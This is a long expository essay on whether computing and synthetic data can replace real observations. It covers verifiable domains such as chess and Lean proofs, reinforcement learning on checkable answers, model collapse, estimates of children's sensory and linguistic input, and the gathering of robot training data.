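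Records of human games might have shortened AlphaZero's early training, because they contain the results of people's thinking. But the rules already determine the best move in any position, so the records could not have added any information about it. AlphaZero was therefore limited by computing power, and it could generate as many new examples as its processors had time to play.

The same reasoning applies wherever a machine has a complete set of rules and a reliable verifier, a program that checks answers without gathering data from the world. The machine then has all the information relevant to the task, so samples it computes can replace observations.

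Being able to check answers automatically does not guarantee that learning to find them is feasible. A computer can easily check a guess at a pseudorandom generator's 128-bit seed, but a wrong guess gives no hint of which one to try next. Chess is easier because a network can learn that some positions are better than others, even when checkmate is many moves away.

### Formal proofs and computer programs

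Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A permitted step in Lean is like a legal move in chess, and a complete proof is like a win. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes an early system in which a language model searched for Lean proofs. OpenAI added each new proof to the model's training data, which helped the model prove harder statements.

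*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because Lean checks each proof against the statement as written. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it needed days of computing.

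Systems of this kind have kept improving. The leading entry on the Lean project's public leaderboard of hard problems once had 45 solutions, and the leader in a later copy had 264. The organisers may have added problems in between, so the two numbers do not measure the improvement exactly.

Programming has a weaker verifier. A computer can run a program on test inputs and compare its output with the expected output, but the tests cover only some inputs. If no test contains a repeated number, a sorting program that deletes repeats can pass them all, and training on those tests would reward the error. A program can also pass every test without doing what the customer wanted.

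### How much one attempt teaches

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on large collections of problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the problems, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe one version in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0 by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code against tests.

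Training then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. It therefore makes good steps less likely when they appear in a failed attempt, and harmless mistakes more likely when they appear in a successful one. These errors tend to cancel only over many attempts.

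A verdict of right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and it supplies much less when the model nearly always fails.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. Useful questions are therefore neither too hard nor too easy for the current model.

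An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, and the model has to generate all of them to get one bit of feedback. Reading provides far more feedback, because the model predicts every token of a text. At Chinchilla's estimated loss, 10,000 tokens of text contain about 28,000 bits that the model failed to predict, although many of them are noise.

According to DeepSeek's published figures, its R1-Zero model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Marking each attempt right or wrong yields at most one bit, so the marks for the whole run contain at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Training took 512 processors about 198 hours, so each attempt used roughly 69 seconds of one processor's time, including the time spent adjusting the model. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, each success would take about 19 processor-hours.

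Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt at the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But DeepSeek had already trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Unlike AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, R1-Zero learned to make better use of knowledge that came mostly from people's writing.

### Hundreds of new mathematical results

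On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They cover 372 families of related results, many of them on questions that had been open for years. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. The average published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a figure that probably leaves out the failures.

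OpenAI had Lean versions of only about 42 per cent of the main results, and warned that some of the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. It also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before anyone relied on it.

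Outside mathematicians have checked only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

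Lean also cannot check that a formal statement matches the one in the written paper, so for now only people can do that. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, so the model may have produced two different proofs.

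Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, which describes Hansen's work, also reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Blanc and colleagues relied on a randomised version of that hypothesis for the stronger of their two results on trading data for computing. If the disproof is correct, that result loses its basis, but the weaker one is unaffected.

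The release is strong evidence that computing can produce new mathematics without new observations, even if a fair number of the unchecked results turn out to be wrong. It is weaker evidence about training, because the manuscripts show what the finished model can derive but little about how it learned.

### Rewriting what people wrote

Most writing is about things that no program can verify. Developers still generate training text on these subjects, often by having a model rephrase existing documents. An encyclopedia article might become a conversation, a list of questions and answers, or a plainer account for children. If the model works only from the article, these versions add no facts and may introduce errors.

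Rephrasing can still help, because a model that reads one article ten times may memorise its wording, while ten different versions have only the facts in common. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this on encyclopedia text in *Kimi K2* (2025). A model that read the original text ten times answered 23.8 per cent of short factual questions correctly. The score was 27.4 per cent for a model that read one rephrased version ten times, and 28.9 per cent for one that read ten different rephrased versions once each. The computing used for rephrasing therefore helped the model learn more from the same source text.

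A model can also write training text without a source document. It then draws on what it learned in training, including its errors, and nothing in the process corrects them. Repeatedly training models on such text can make them worse.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a data set of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated this for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict as it is for the model. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34, but it rose again in later generations. Given the start of a passage on medieval architecture,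 the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each training set, the models deteriorated only slightly.

A small example shows how the errors build up. Suppose a researcher measures 100 adults, whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, and calculates their average height. The typical error in that average is 7/√100, or 0.7 centimetres. The researcher then discards the measurements, has a computer generate 100 heights around the average with the same standard deviation, and calculates a new average. Each round adds a random error with a variance of 0.7², so after *G* rounds, counting the real measurements as the first, the variance of the total error is *G* × 0.7². One round of generated data therefore doubles the variance, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*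 (2024) describes the same doubling in a wide range of statistical models.

If the computer also estimates the spread of heights from each sample, the spread tends to shrink. With the usual maximum-likelihood formula, the variance falls on average by 1 per cent a round, to 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people almost disappear from the data. Similarly, language models trained on generated text lose rare words and subjects first.

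Suppose the researcher instead keeps all the heights, real and imaginary, and averages the whole collection each time. The new batch is then only 1/*k* of the data in round *k*, so its random error moves the average by only 1/*k* as much. The variance after *G* rounds is

0.7² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*G*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Rounds of averaging | Typical error if new data replace old | Typical error if new data join old |
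|---|---|---|
| 1 (real heights only) | 0.70 cm | 0.70 cm |
| 2 | 0.99 cm | 0.78 cm |
| 10 | 2.2 cm | 0.87 cm |
| 100 | 7.0 cm | 0.90 cm |
| Unlimited | Grows without limit | 0.90 cm |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), proved that the same limit applies to linear regression, a method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. They also trained small language models, with 9 to about 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The loss rose when each generation of models trained only on the previous generation's stories, but not when it trained on the original stories and all the generated ones. They found the same difference in models that generate faces and molecular structures.

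*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing real and generated data generally leaves a lasting error unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The proof compares a mixture with the same total amount of purely real data. Suppose a generator makes everyone a centimetre too tall, and half of the heights in a collection come from it. The average will then be half a centimetre too high, however large the collection is. This lasting error doesn't grow with each generation.

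The two results are therefore compatible, and much of the dispute comes from using "collapse" for both a lasting loss of accuracy and an error that grows without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the share of real data can fall towards zero while the error stays limited. In the height example, measurements of real people make up only 1 per cent of the data after 100 rounds. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation protects sufficiently well-behaved models, but it also constructs others that collapse badly even when all the real data remain.

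Developers can keep archives of older human text, so their practice is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. AI-written pages on the web therefore seem unlikely to cause sudden model collapse, though they can still lower the quality of new data.

The imaginary heights never improved the estimate because the first average already used all the information about average height in the 100 measurements. The teachers of Kim and colleagues' student models, however, had left much of the original text unused, so the text they generated could still improve the students. A verifier can help further by removing wrong answers before the next model trains on them.

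### More runs of the same simulator

A simulator also generates data from rules, but rules for the physical world are usually approximate. Suppose a program simulates something *S* times and averages the results. Let *b* be the difference between the simulator's long-run average and the truth, and let σ be the standard deviation of individual runs. If the runs are independent, the average of *S* runs has a variance of σ²/*S* around the simulator's own long-run average, which is itself off by *b*. Therefore

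expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*S*

For example, suppose a theatre wants to know how long it takes on average to evacuate a full house. The true average is 300 seconds, but people in the simulator walk slightly too slowly, so its long-run average is 312 seconds. Individual evacuation times, real or simulated, have a standard deviation of 60 seconds.

| Simulated runs | *b*² | σ²/*S* | Typical error |
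|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3,600 | 61.2 seconds |
| 25 | 144 | 144 | 17.0 seconds |
| 100 | 144 | 36 | 13.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 144 | 0.36 | 12.0 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 144 | 0.0036 | 12.0 seconds |

The first hundred simulator runs reduce the error a great deal, but the next 999,900 reduce it by only 1.4 seconds, to about 12 seconds. Without any simulator, 25 real drills would also give a typical error of 12 seconds (60/√25). For this question, 26 drills would therefore give a smaller typical error than unlimited runs of the simulator.

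The theatre also needs real drills to find out that the simulator is wrong. After nine drills, the average has a typical error of 20 seconds, so a gap of 12 seconds could easily be chance. It would take about 100 drills to reduce the typical error to half the gap. Computing can help by testing which assumptions affect the answer most. The theatre might then measure people's walking speed directly, which is much cheaper than emptying the building 100 times.

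In chess, *b* is zero because the rules that AlphaZero simulates are the rules of the real game. When developers train robots in simulation, *b* is not zero, and they know it only partly.

### From proofs to physical facts

Success in games and mathematics suggests that computing could also settle physical questions where people know the laws accurately and have measured the starting conditions. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead. A machine that reasons better could probably find many more such consequences of existing theories and measurements, including some that would take human scientists decades to find.

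Calculation cannot show that a theory is right. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. A proof about the equations can show what they imply in extreme conditions, but only an experiment can show whether water behaves that way. Similarly, no known set of rules is complete enough to predict from first principles whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. A program could simulate a million patients, but their liver responses would reflect the program's assumptions.

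Physicists often trust a theory without a proof because measurements support it. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists think the question matters little because the theory's predictions already match the data.

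## Measurements of how much people and machines take in

People are the usual example of a learner that does a great deal with a fixed supply of observations. They cannot add more eyes or ears, yet most children speak fluently by the age of four or five, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. For the same four-year-old, the supply of observations could be less than 100 megabytes or more than 20,000 terabytes, depending on where one measures it.

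### From the eye to the brain

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain through ganglion cells. Each cell sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along its own fibre in the optic nerve. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded these spikes in guinea pig retinas while playing films of natural scenes. They played each film, which lasted 20 to 27 seconds, 60 to 100 times.

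Repeating a film separates signal from noise, because spikes that recur at the same moments on every showing carry information about the film, while much of the variation between showings is noise. Koch and colleagues measured how much each cell's firing varied over the whole film, then subtracted how much it varied between showings of the same moment. The total variation averaged 91 per cent of the most a cell could produce at its firing rate, and noise made up 65 percentage points of that. The remaining 26 per cent is about 10 bits a second for a cell with a capacity of 40 bits a second.

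The seven types of cell that Koch and colleagues studied sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average. They multiplied each type's rate by the number of such cells and assumed 9 bits a second for the 30 per cent of fibres that belonged to other types. This gave about 875,000 bits a second for the roughly 100,000 fibres in the guinea pig's optic nerve. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so at the same rate per fibre it would carry nearly 9 million bits a second, a rate they compare to that of an Ethernet connection.

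The human figure assumes that our cells behave like a guinea pig's, and rates vary between experiments. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. The human figure also assumes that every fibre carries independent information, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, a computer tracked a moving bar from the spikes of salamander cells. Its accuracy improved rapidly as the first cells were added, but adding more made almost no difference. Cells probably duplicate less information when they respond to a full scene, because a moving bar provides little information beyond its position, but the true total is still likely to be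 lower than the simple sum.

### Ten bits a second

People act on very little of what reaches their eyes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people handle information in tasks with a clear standard of success. A skilled typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second. Each letter of English supplies about one bit, because the earlier letters make it easy to guess, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so each order holds about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second.

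| Task | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The cones in one eye, which detect colour and fine detail, could transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Using round figures of a billion bits a second for input and ten for output, Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain reduces its input by a factor of 100 million, which they consider unexplained.

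Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure ignores pressing a key slightly harder, because this does not change the text. The figure for the cones includes every change that a cell can reliably signal, whether or not anything depends on it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits a second, with ten positions for each group and ten readings a second. But this treats every posture as equally likely and unrelated to the one a tenth of a second earlier. Discounting predictable movements, as Zheng and Meister discount predictable letters, would lower that figure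 considerably.

For learning, it matters more whether the brain stores information that such tasks never reveal. Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain stores much of this information. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 provides about two bits of information (log₂(180/40)). At 10 bits a second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

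The kittens show that an enormous amount of input can leave a very small lasting change. They are weaker evidence about human memory in general, because the direction of stripes takes unusually few bits to describe, and someone who can recognise thousands of faces must have stored far more than two bits. Language models also keep only a fraction of their input. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 60 terabytes of text, while its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Comparing what a person retains with everything a model is trained on would therefore be misleading.

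### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, uses the eye's high data rate to argue that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence through text alone. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces his calculation of what a child has seen by the age of four:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

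LeCun compares this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes a token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes (20 terabytes) of text, so the child has taken in 58 times as much data. He gave essentially the same figures in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The number of waking hours has little effect on the result. 16,000 hours is 11 a day, and one more hour a day would add only 9 per cent. The rate per fibre matters much more. Ten bytes a second is 80 bits, about nine times the average that Koch and colleagues measured. Zheng and Meister allow up to 100 bits a second per fibre, but only for cells responding to particularly strong stimuli. *The restless brain* gives even lower figures than Koch and colleagues, with about a million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal.

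| Where the measurement applies | Bits a second | Terabytes by age four | Compared with 20 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of both eyes | 3.2 billion | 23,000 | 1,150 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 160 million | 1,150 | 58 times |
| Optic nerves, guinea pig rate | 17.5 million | 126 | 6 times |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7.2 | About a third |
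| Reaching visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 0.072 | 1/280 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.000072 | 1/280,000 |

The size of the text also depends on how it is stored. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes as characters. They take up 20 terabytes if each token is stored as a two-byte number, which is enough for a vocabulary of 65,536. Compressed using Chinchilla's predictions, at about 2.8 bits per token, they would take up about 3.5 terabytes.

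LeCun has since changed his figures. In a 2026 talk in Paris, he put both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The new figure for the child implies about 0.9 bytes a second per fibre, close to the 1.1 that Koch and colleagues found in guinea pigs. This rate is better supported than his earlier one, but under the new figures the child no longer has an advantage in raw data.

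### Redundant video and blind children

Much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. High-definition video at 30 frames a second needs about 1.5 billion bits a second uncompressed, but people stream it at about 5 million, according to The New York Times. At the streaming rate, video of a four-year-old's waking life would take up 36 terabytes, slightly less than twice LeCun's original estimate for a language model's training text.

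LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but considers this an advantage for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its input from the rest. A learner does need some predictability, because it can learn nothing from random static. But once a child knows that cups fall, the child learns very little from seeing another one fall. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed and may contain more knowledge per byte than vision. Finzi and colleagues' estimates of learnable structure lend his objection some support, since they were highest for text and lowest for small photographs.

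Machines have plenty of video to learn from. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so in about half an hour the site receives as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun blames the method of learning. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of video. He proposes that models predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. If this works, the main obstacle was how models learned from video, and his byte count is a poor argument that they lacked data.

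Children who are blind from birth provide a more direct test, because they receive almost none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. They still learn to speak and reason, though on average they start talking some months later. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny reported in 2019 that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the shape and texture of animals. The two groups agreed least about colour, which sighted people can put into words most easily. This suggests that the blind adults had inferred much of what they knew instead of memorising descriptions.

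So neither language nor abstract reasoning requires much visual input. This doesn't show that text alone would be enough, because blind children also hear, touch and move around. At LeCun's rate of 10 bytes a second per fibre, the roughly 60,000 fibres in the two auditory nerves would deliver 35 terabytes by age four, more than the text in his original comparison.

### Words heard and words read

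Counting words reverses the comparison, with machines taking in far more than children. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates a deliberately high limit of 105 million words by age four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The true number is probably a tenth or a hundredth of this. Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded American families in the 1980s, estimated totals of 13 to 45 million, depending on the family. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, at least 100,000 times as many as any four-year-old has heard.

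The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, measures how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears. Contestants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, including transcribed conversation, children's books and film subtitles. One of the main tests shows a model pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was right about 85 per cent of the time. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, did about as well. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time.

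A small text therefore contains enough evidence for a good deal of English grammar. But ELC-BERT was trained on its text hundreds of times, whereas a child goes through childhood once. In 2025 the organisers limited contestants to ten passes. After the 2024 round, they had found a strong relationship between the computing used in training and the average score. Models trained on so little text also did only somewhat better than guessing on questions about basic facts of the physical and social world. In the 2024 track for text with pictures, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding images did not automatically help.

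### Recordings from a child's head

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model used 61 hours of this video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, which contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. It learned to give a frame and an utterance similar internal descriptions if they occurred together, and different ones otherwise.

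Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and it picked the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When Vong's group trained their own model on randomly paired frames and utterances, its score fell almost to chance. The model trained on the correct pairs scored only about 35 per cent on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds. It had linked many words to things in one child's home but was much worse than a toddler at recognising those things elsewhere.

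Later work used more video. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained models without any words, on up to 200 hours of video from cameras worn by children. On average, the best did about 70 per cent as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The BabyView project collected 493 hours of sharper recordings and found that models trained on more of this video scored higher, but still below models trained on curated photographs.

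Nobody has trained a machine on a recording of a whole childhood, so estimates of what it could learn from one are extrapolations, and they differ widely. In 2021 Orhan estimated that existing methods would need on the order of a million years of natural video to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023 he estimated that about 20,000 hours would be enough, or roughly five years of waking life. The earlier estimate was based on increasing only the amount of video, while the later one was also based on larger models and sharper images, both of which take more computing. If the later estimate is even roughly right, a child's visual input contains enough information for this task, and the models behind the earlier estimate were too small to use it.

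### Why people need so few words

Evolution may have given children a head start. Their genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little for a detailed description of the world, but the prior it encodes could still be strong. Twenty well-chosen bits are enough to rule out all but one in a million hypotheses, and a genome could have billions of them. Zheng and Meister also describe how genes can specify a brain compactly. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, so changing one gene can alter the same circuit in thousands of places.

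Newly hatched chicks can learn to recognise an object from new angles after seeing little else in their lives. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) simulated what such chicks saw, trained general-purpose image models on it, and found that the models could do this too. This skill, at least, does not require much special knowledge from evolution. Evolution also had no time to prepare people for algebra or driving, though it may have given them more general abilities that help with both. Language is different because people invented it and each generation passes on the forms that children can learn.

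Children also choose much of their input. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw toy after toy on the floor and watch each one fall. He defines curiosity as trying actions whose results one cannot yet predict, and this can be much more informative than watching at random. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein had one kitten walk around a drum while pulling another in a small basket, so both saw nearly the same things. Afterwards, only the walking kittens avoided an apparent drop. But children with severe muscle weakness from infancy usually develop normal language and reasoning, so these abilities cannot depend on much physical exploration.

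Vong's model could not choose what it saw, but its video recorded what the child wearing the camera chose to turn towards. Sven Bambach and colleagues (2018) found that image models learned to recognise toys better from toddlers' camera views than from those of the parents playing with the toddlers, partly because toddlers hold things close, so they fill the view. A machine that learns from such recordings can get some of the benefit of a child's choices.

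People may also learn better from each example. The best methods for learning from small amounts of text have so far needed about 5 to 13 times less text than ordinary training, while Llama 3 was trained on at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. A better method may take more computing per word. In 2020, the funder Open Philanthropy published an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Over 16,000 waking hours, the central figure gives about 6 × 10²² operations, a hundredth of what Llama 3-70B used in training. But for a child who has heard 30 million words, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per word, over 3,000 times as many as the model used.

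Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, so the figure per word is only suggestive, but it fits the experiments in which more computing partly made up for a shortage of text. These explanations can all be true at once. Nobody has separated their contributions, because researchers cannot change a child's genome or give a language model the experiences of a growing child.

### Similar input, different results

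One commenter in the 2015 exchange took differences in cleverness between people as a sign that the amount of input does not limit people. Two classmates do receive nearly the same number of bits through the optic nerve.

The useful input that children get can vary widely. A child who reads easily tends to read more, ask more questions and choose friends who do the same, so an early difference in ability becomes a difference in experience. Comparing identical twins who grew up apart does not separate the two, because twins with similar talents may seek out similar books. Schooling offers a better test because laws sometimes make one group of children stay in school longer than another for reasons unrelated to ability. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined such studies with others and found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points.

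Better input therefore improves results for the same brains, which the commenter's argument does not account for. But an extra year at school barely changes how many bits reach the eyes, so the commenter may still be right that people do not lack raw input.

### Quantity and content

The thirty million words a child hears contain about 19 megabytes of information, at five letters a word and one bit a letter. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult speaker stores about 1.5 megabytes of knowledge about English, most of it about what words mean. The speech therefore contains enough information to supply what the child learns, even without counting tone of voice or the surrounding scene. This comparison does not show whether any practical method could extract that information.

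Bit counts are much less useful for comparing sources of data. An hour of black-and-white static, at 640 by 480 pixels and 25 frames a second, contains about 3.5 gigabytes of data that no program could compress. The words of an hour-long chemistry lecture contain about 6 kilobytes. The static has more than half a million times as many bits as the lecture, but no one could learn chemistry from it.

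## Robots, vehicles and laboratories

A robot that picks up glasses needs data connecting what a camera sees to the movements that follow, and the web contains very little of this. Video of a person picking up a glass, for example, does not record how hard the fingers pressed. Somebody has to collect the data by moving real objects, which takes time.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that developers use to train a large model of text and images. Robot data can be collected by remote operation, in which a person steers a robot's every movement while it records its camera images and motor positions. The largest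 data set recorded this way amounted to about one year. At that rate, he calculates, robots would take 100,000 years to match the chatbots' training data.

The calculation assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, though nobody knows whether this is true. It also assumes that people will keep collecting data at the same rate, but companies were soon collecting it much faster.

| Data set | Date | Hours | Years, day and night | Source of the data |
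|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest by remote operation | Mid-2025 | About 9,000 | 1 | Robots that people steer |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Mostly devices that people wear |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | Devices that people wear |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | Over 100,000 | 11 | Grippers that people hold |
| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1 million | 114 | Video from people's own viewpoint |

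The figures for the four models come from the companies that built them, and most of these hours did not involve a robot. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* explains that operating robots remotely is slow and expensive and tends to repeat the same tasks in the same rooms. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, therefore gave people handheld grippers with cameras attached, for use in kitchens, shops and factories. Xiaomi (2026) says it also collected 7,200 hours of data with real robots in homes to teach the model how a robot's arm differs from a person's.

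Data from people leave out part of what a robot needs. The video for DYNA-2 contains no motor commands, so its developer estimated them from people's wrist positions and signs of gripping, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Goldberg had not expected anyone to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. He estimated that YouTube held about 35,000 years of video, which is probably much too low, because people upload that much in 14 months at 500 hours a minute.

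Robots that already do useful work can also collect data at little extra cost. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted 100 million packages. He hopes that such fleets will learn related skills and take on new jobs, as Ambi's did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. But a sorting machine collects data mostly about packages, and general-purpose robots cannot collect data at work until they are good enough to be useful there.

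The gap of 100,000 years, or 877 million hours, seems to be mainly a matter of money and organisation. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, which would close the gap in about 1,700 years. But the recordings do not depend on one another, so many people can make them at the same time. If 440,000 people wore cameras for 2,000 hours each, they could close the gap in one year. At $10 an hour, their wages would be about $9 billion.

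### What more hours buy

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one of the few experiments that varied both the amount of robot data and model size. Xiaomi trained models on up to 20,000 hours of gripper data, then gave them all the same further training on robots. It tested them on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in homes that were not in the training data. A model of about 5 billion parameters succeeded 26 per cent of the time with no gripper data, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours, and 75 per cent with all 20,000.

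| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Data doubled, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours | 69% | 75% |
| Model doubled, from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters | 61% | 75% |
| Model doubled, from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters | 75% | 79% |

Xiaomi's researchers call the volume of data the primary bottleneck, because data had a larger effect than model size on how accurately the models predicted movements. The success rates support this much less clearly. Doubling the size of the 5-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 hours of data added 4 percentage points. Doubling the data to reach 20,000 hours had added 6 points, and doubling it again would probably add somewhat less. Even with 100 trials, a success rate of 75 per cent has a typical error of about 4 points, so these results cannot establish whether data or model size limited success more.

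Xiaomi's computing budget also limited the experiment. The company had over 100,000 hours of gripper data but could use only a fifth of it in these comparisons.

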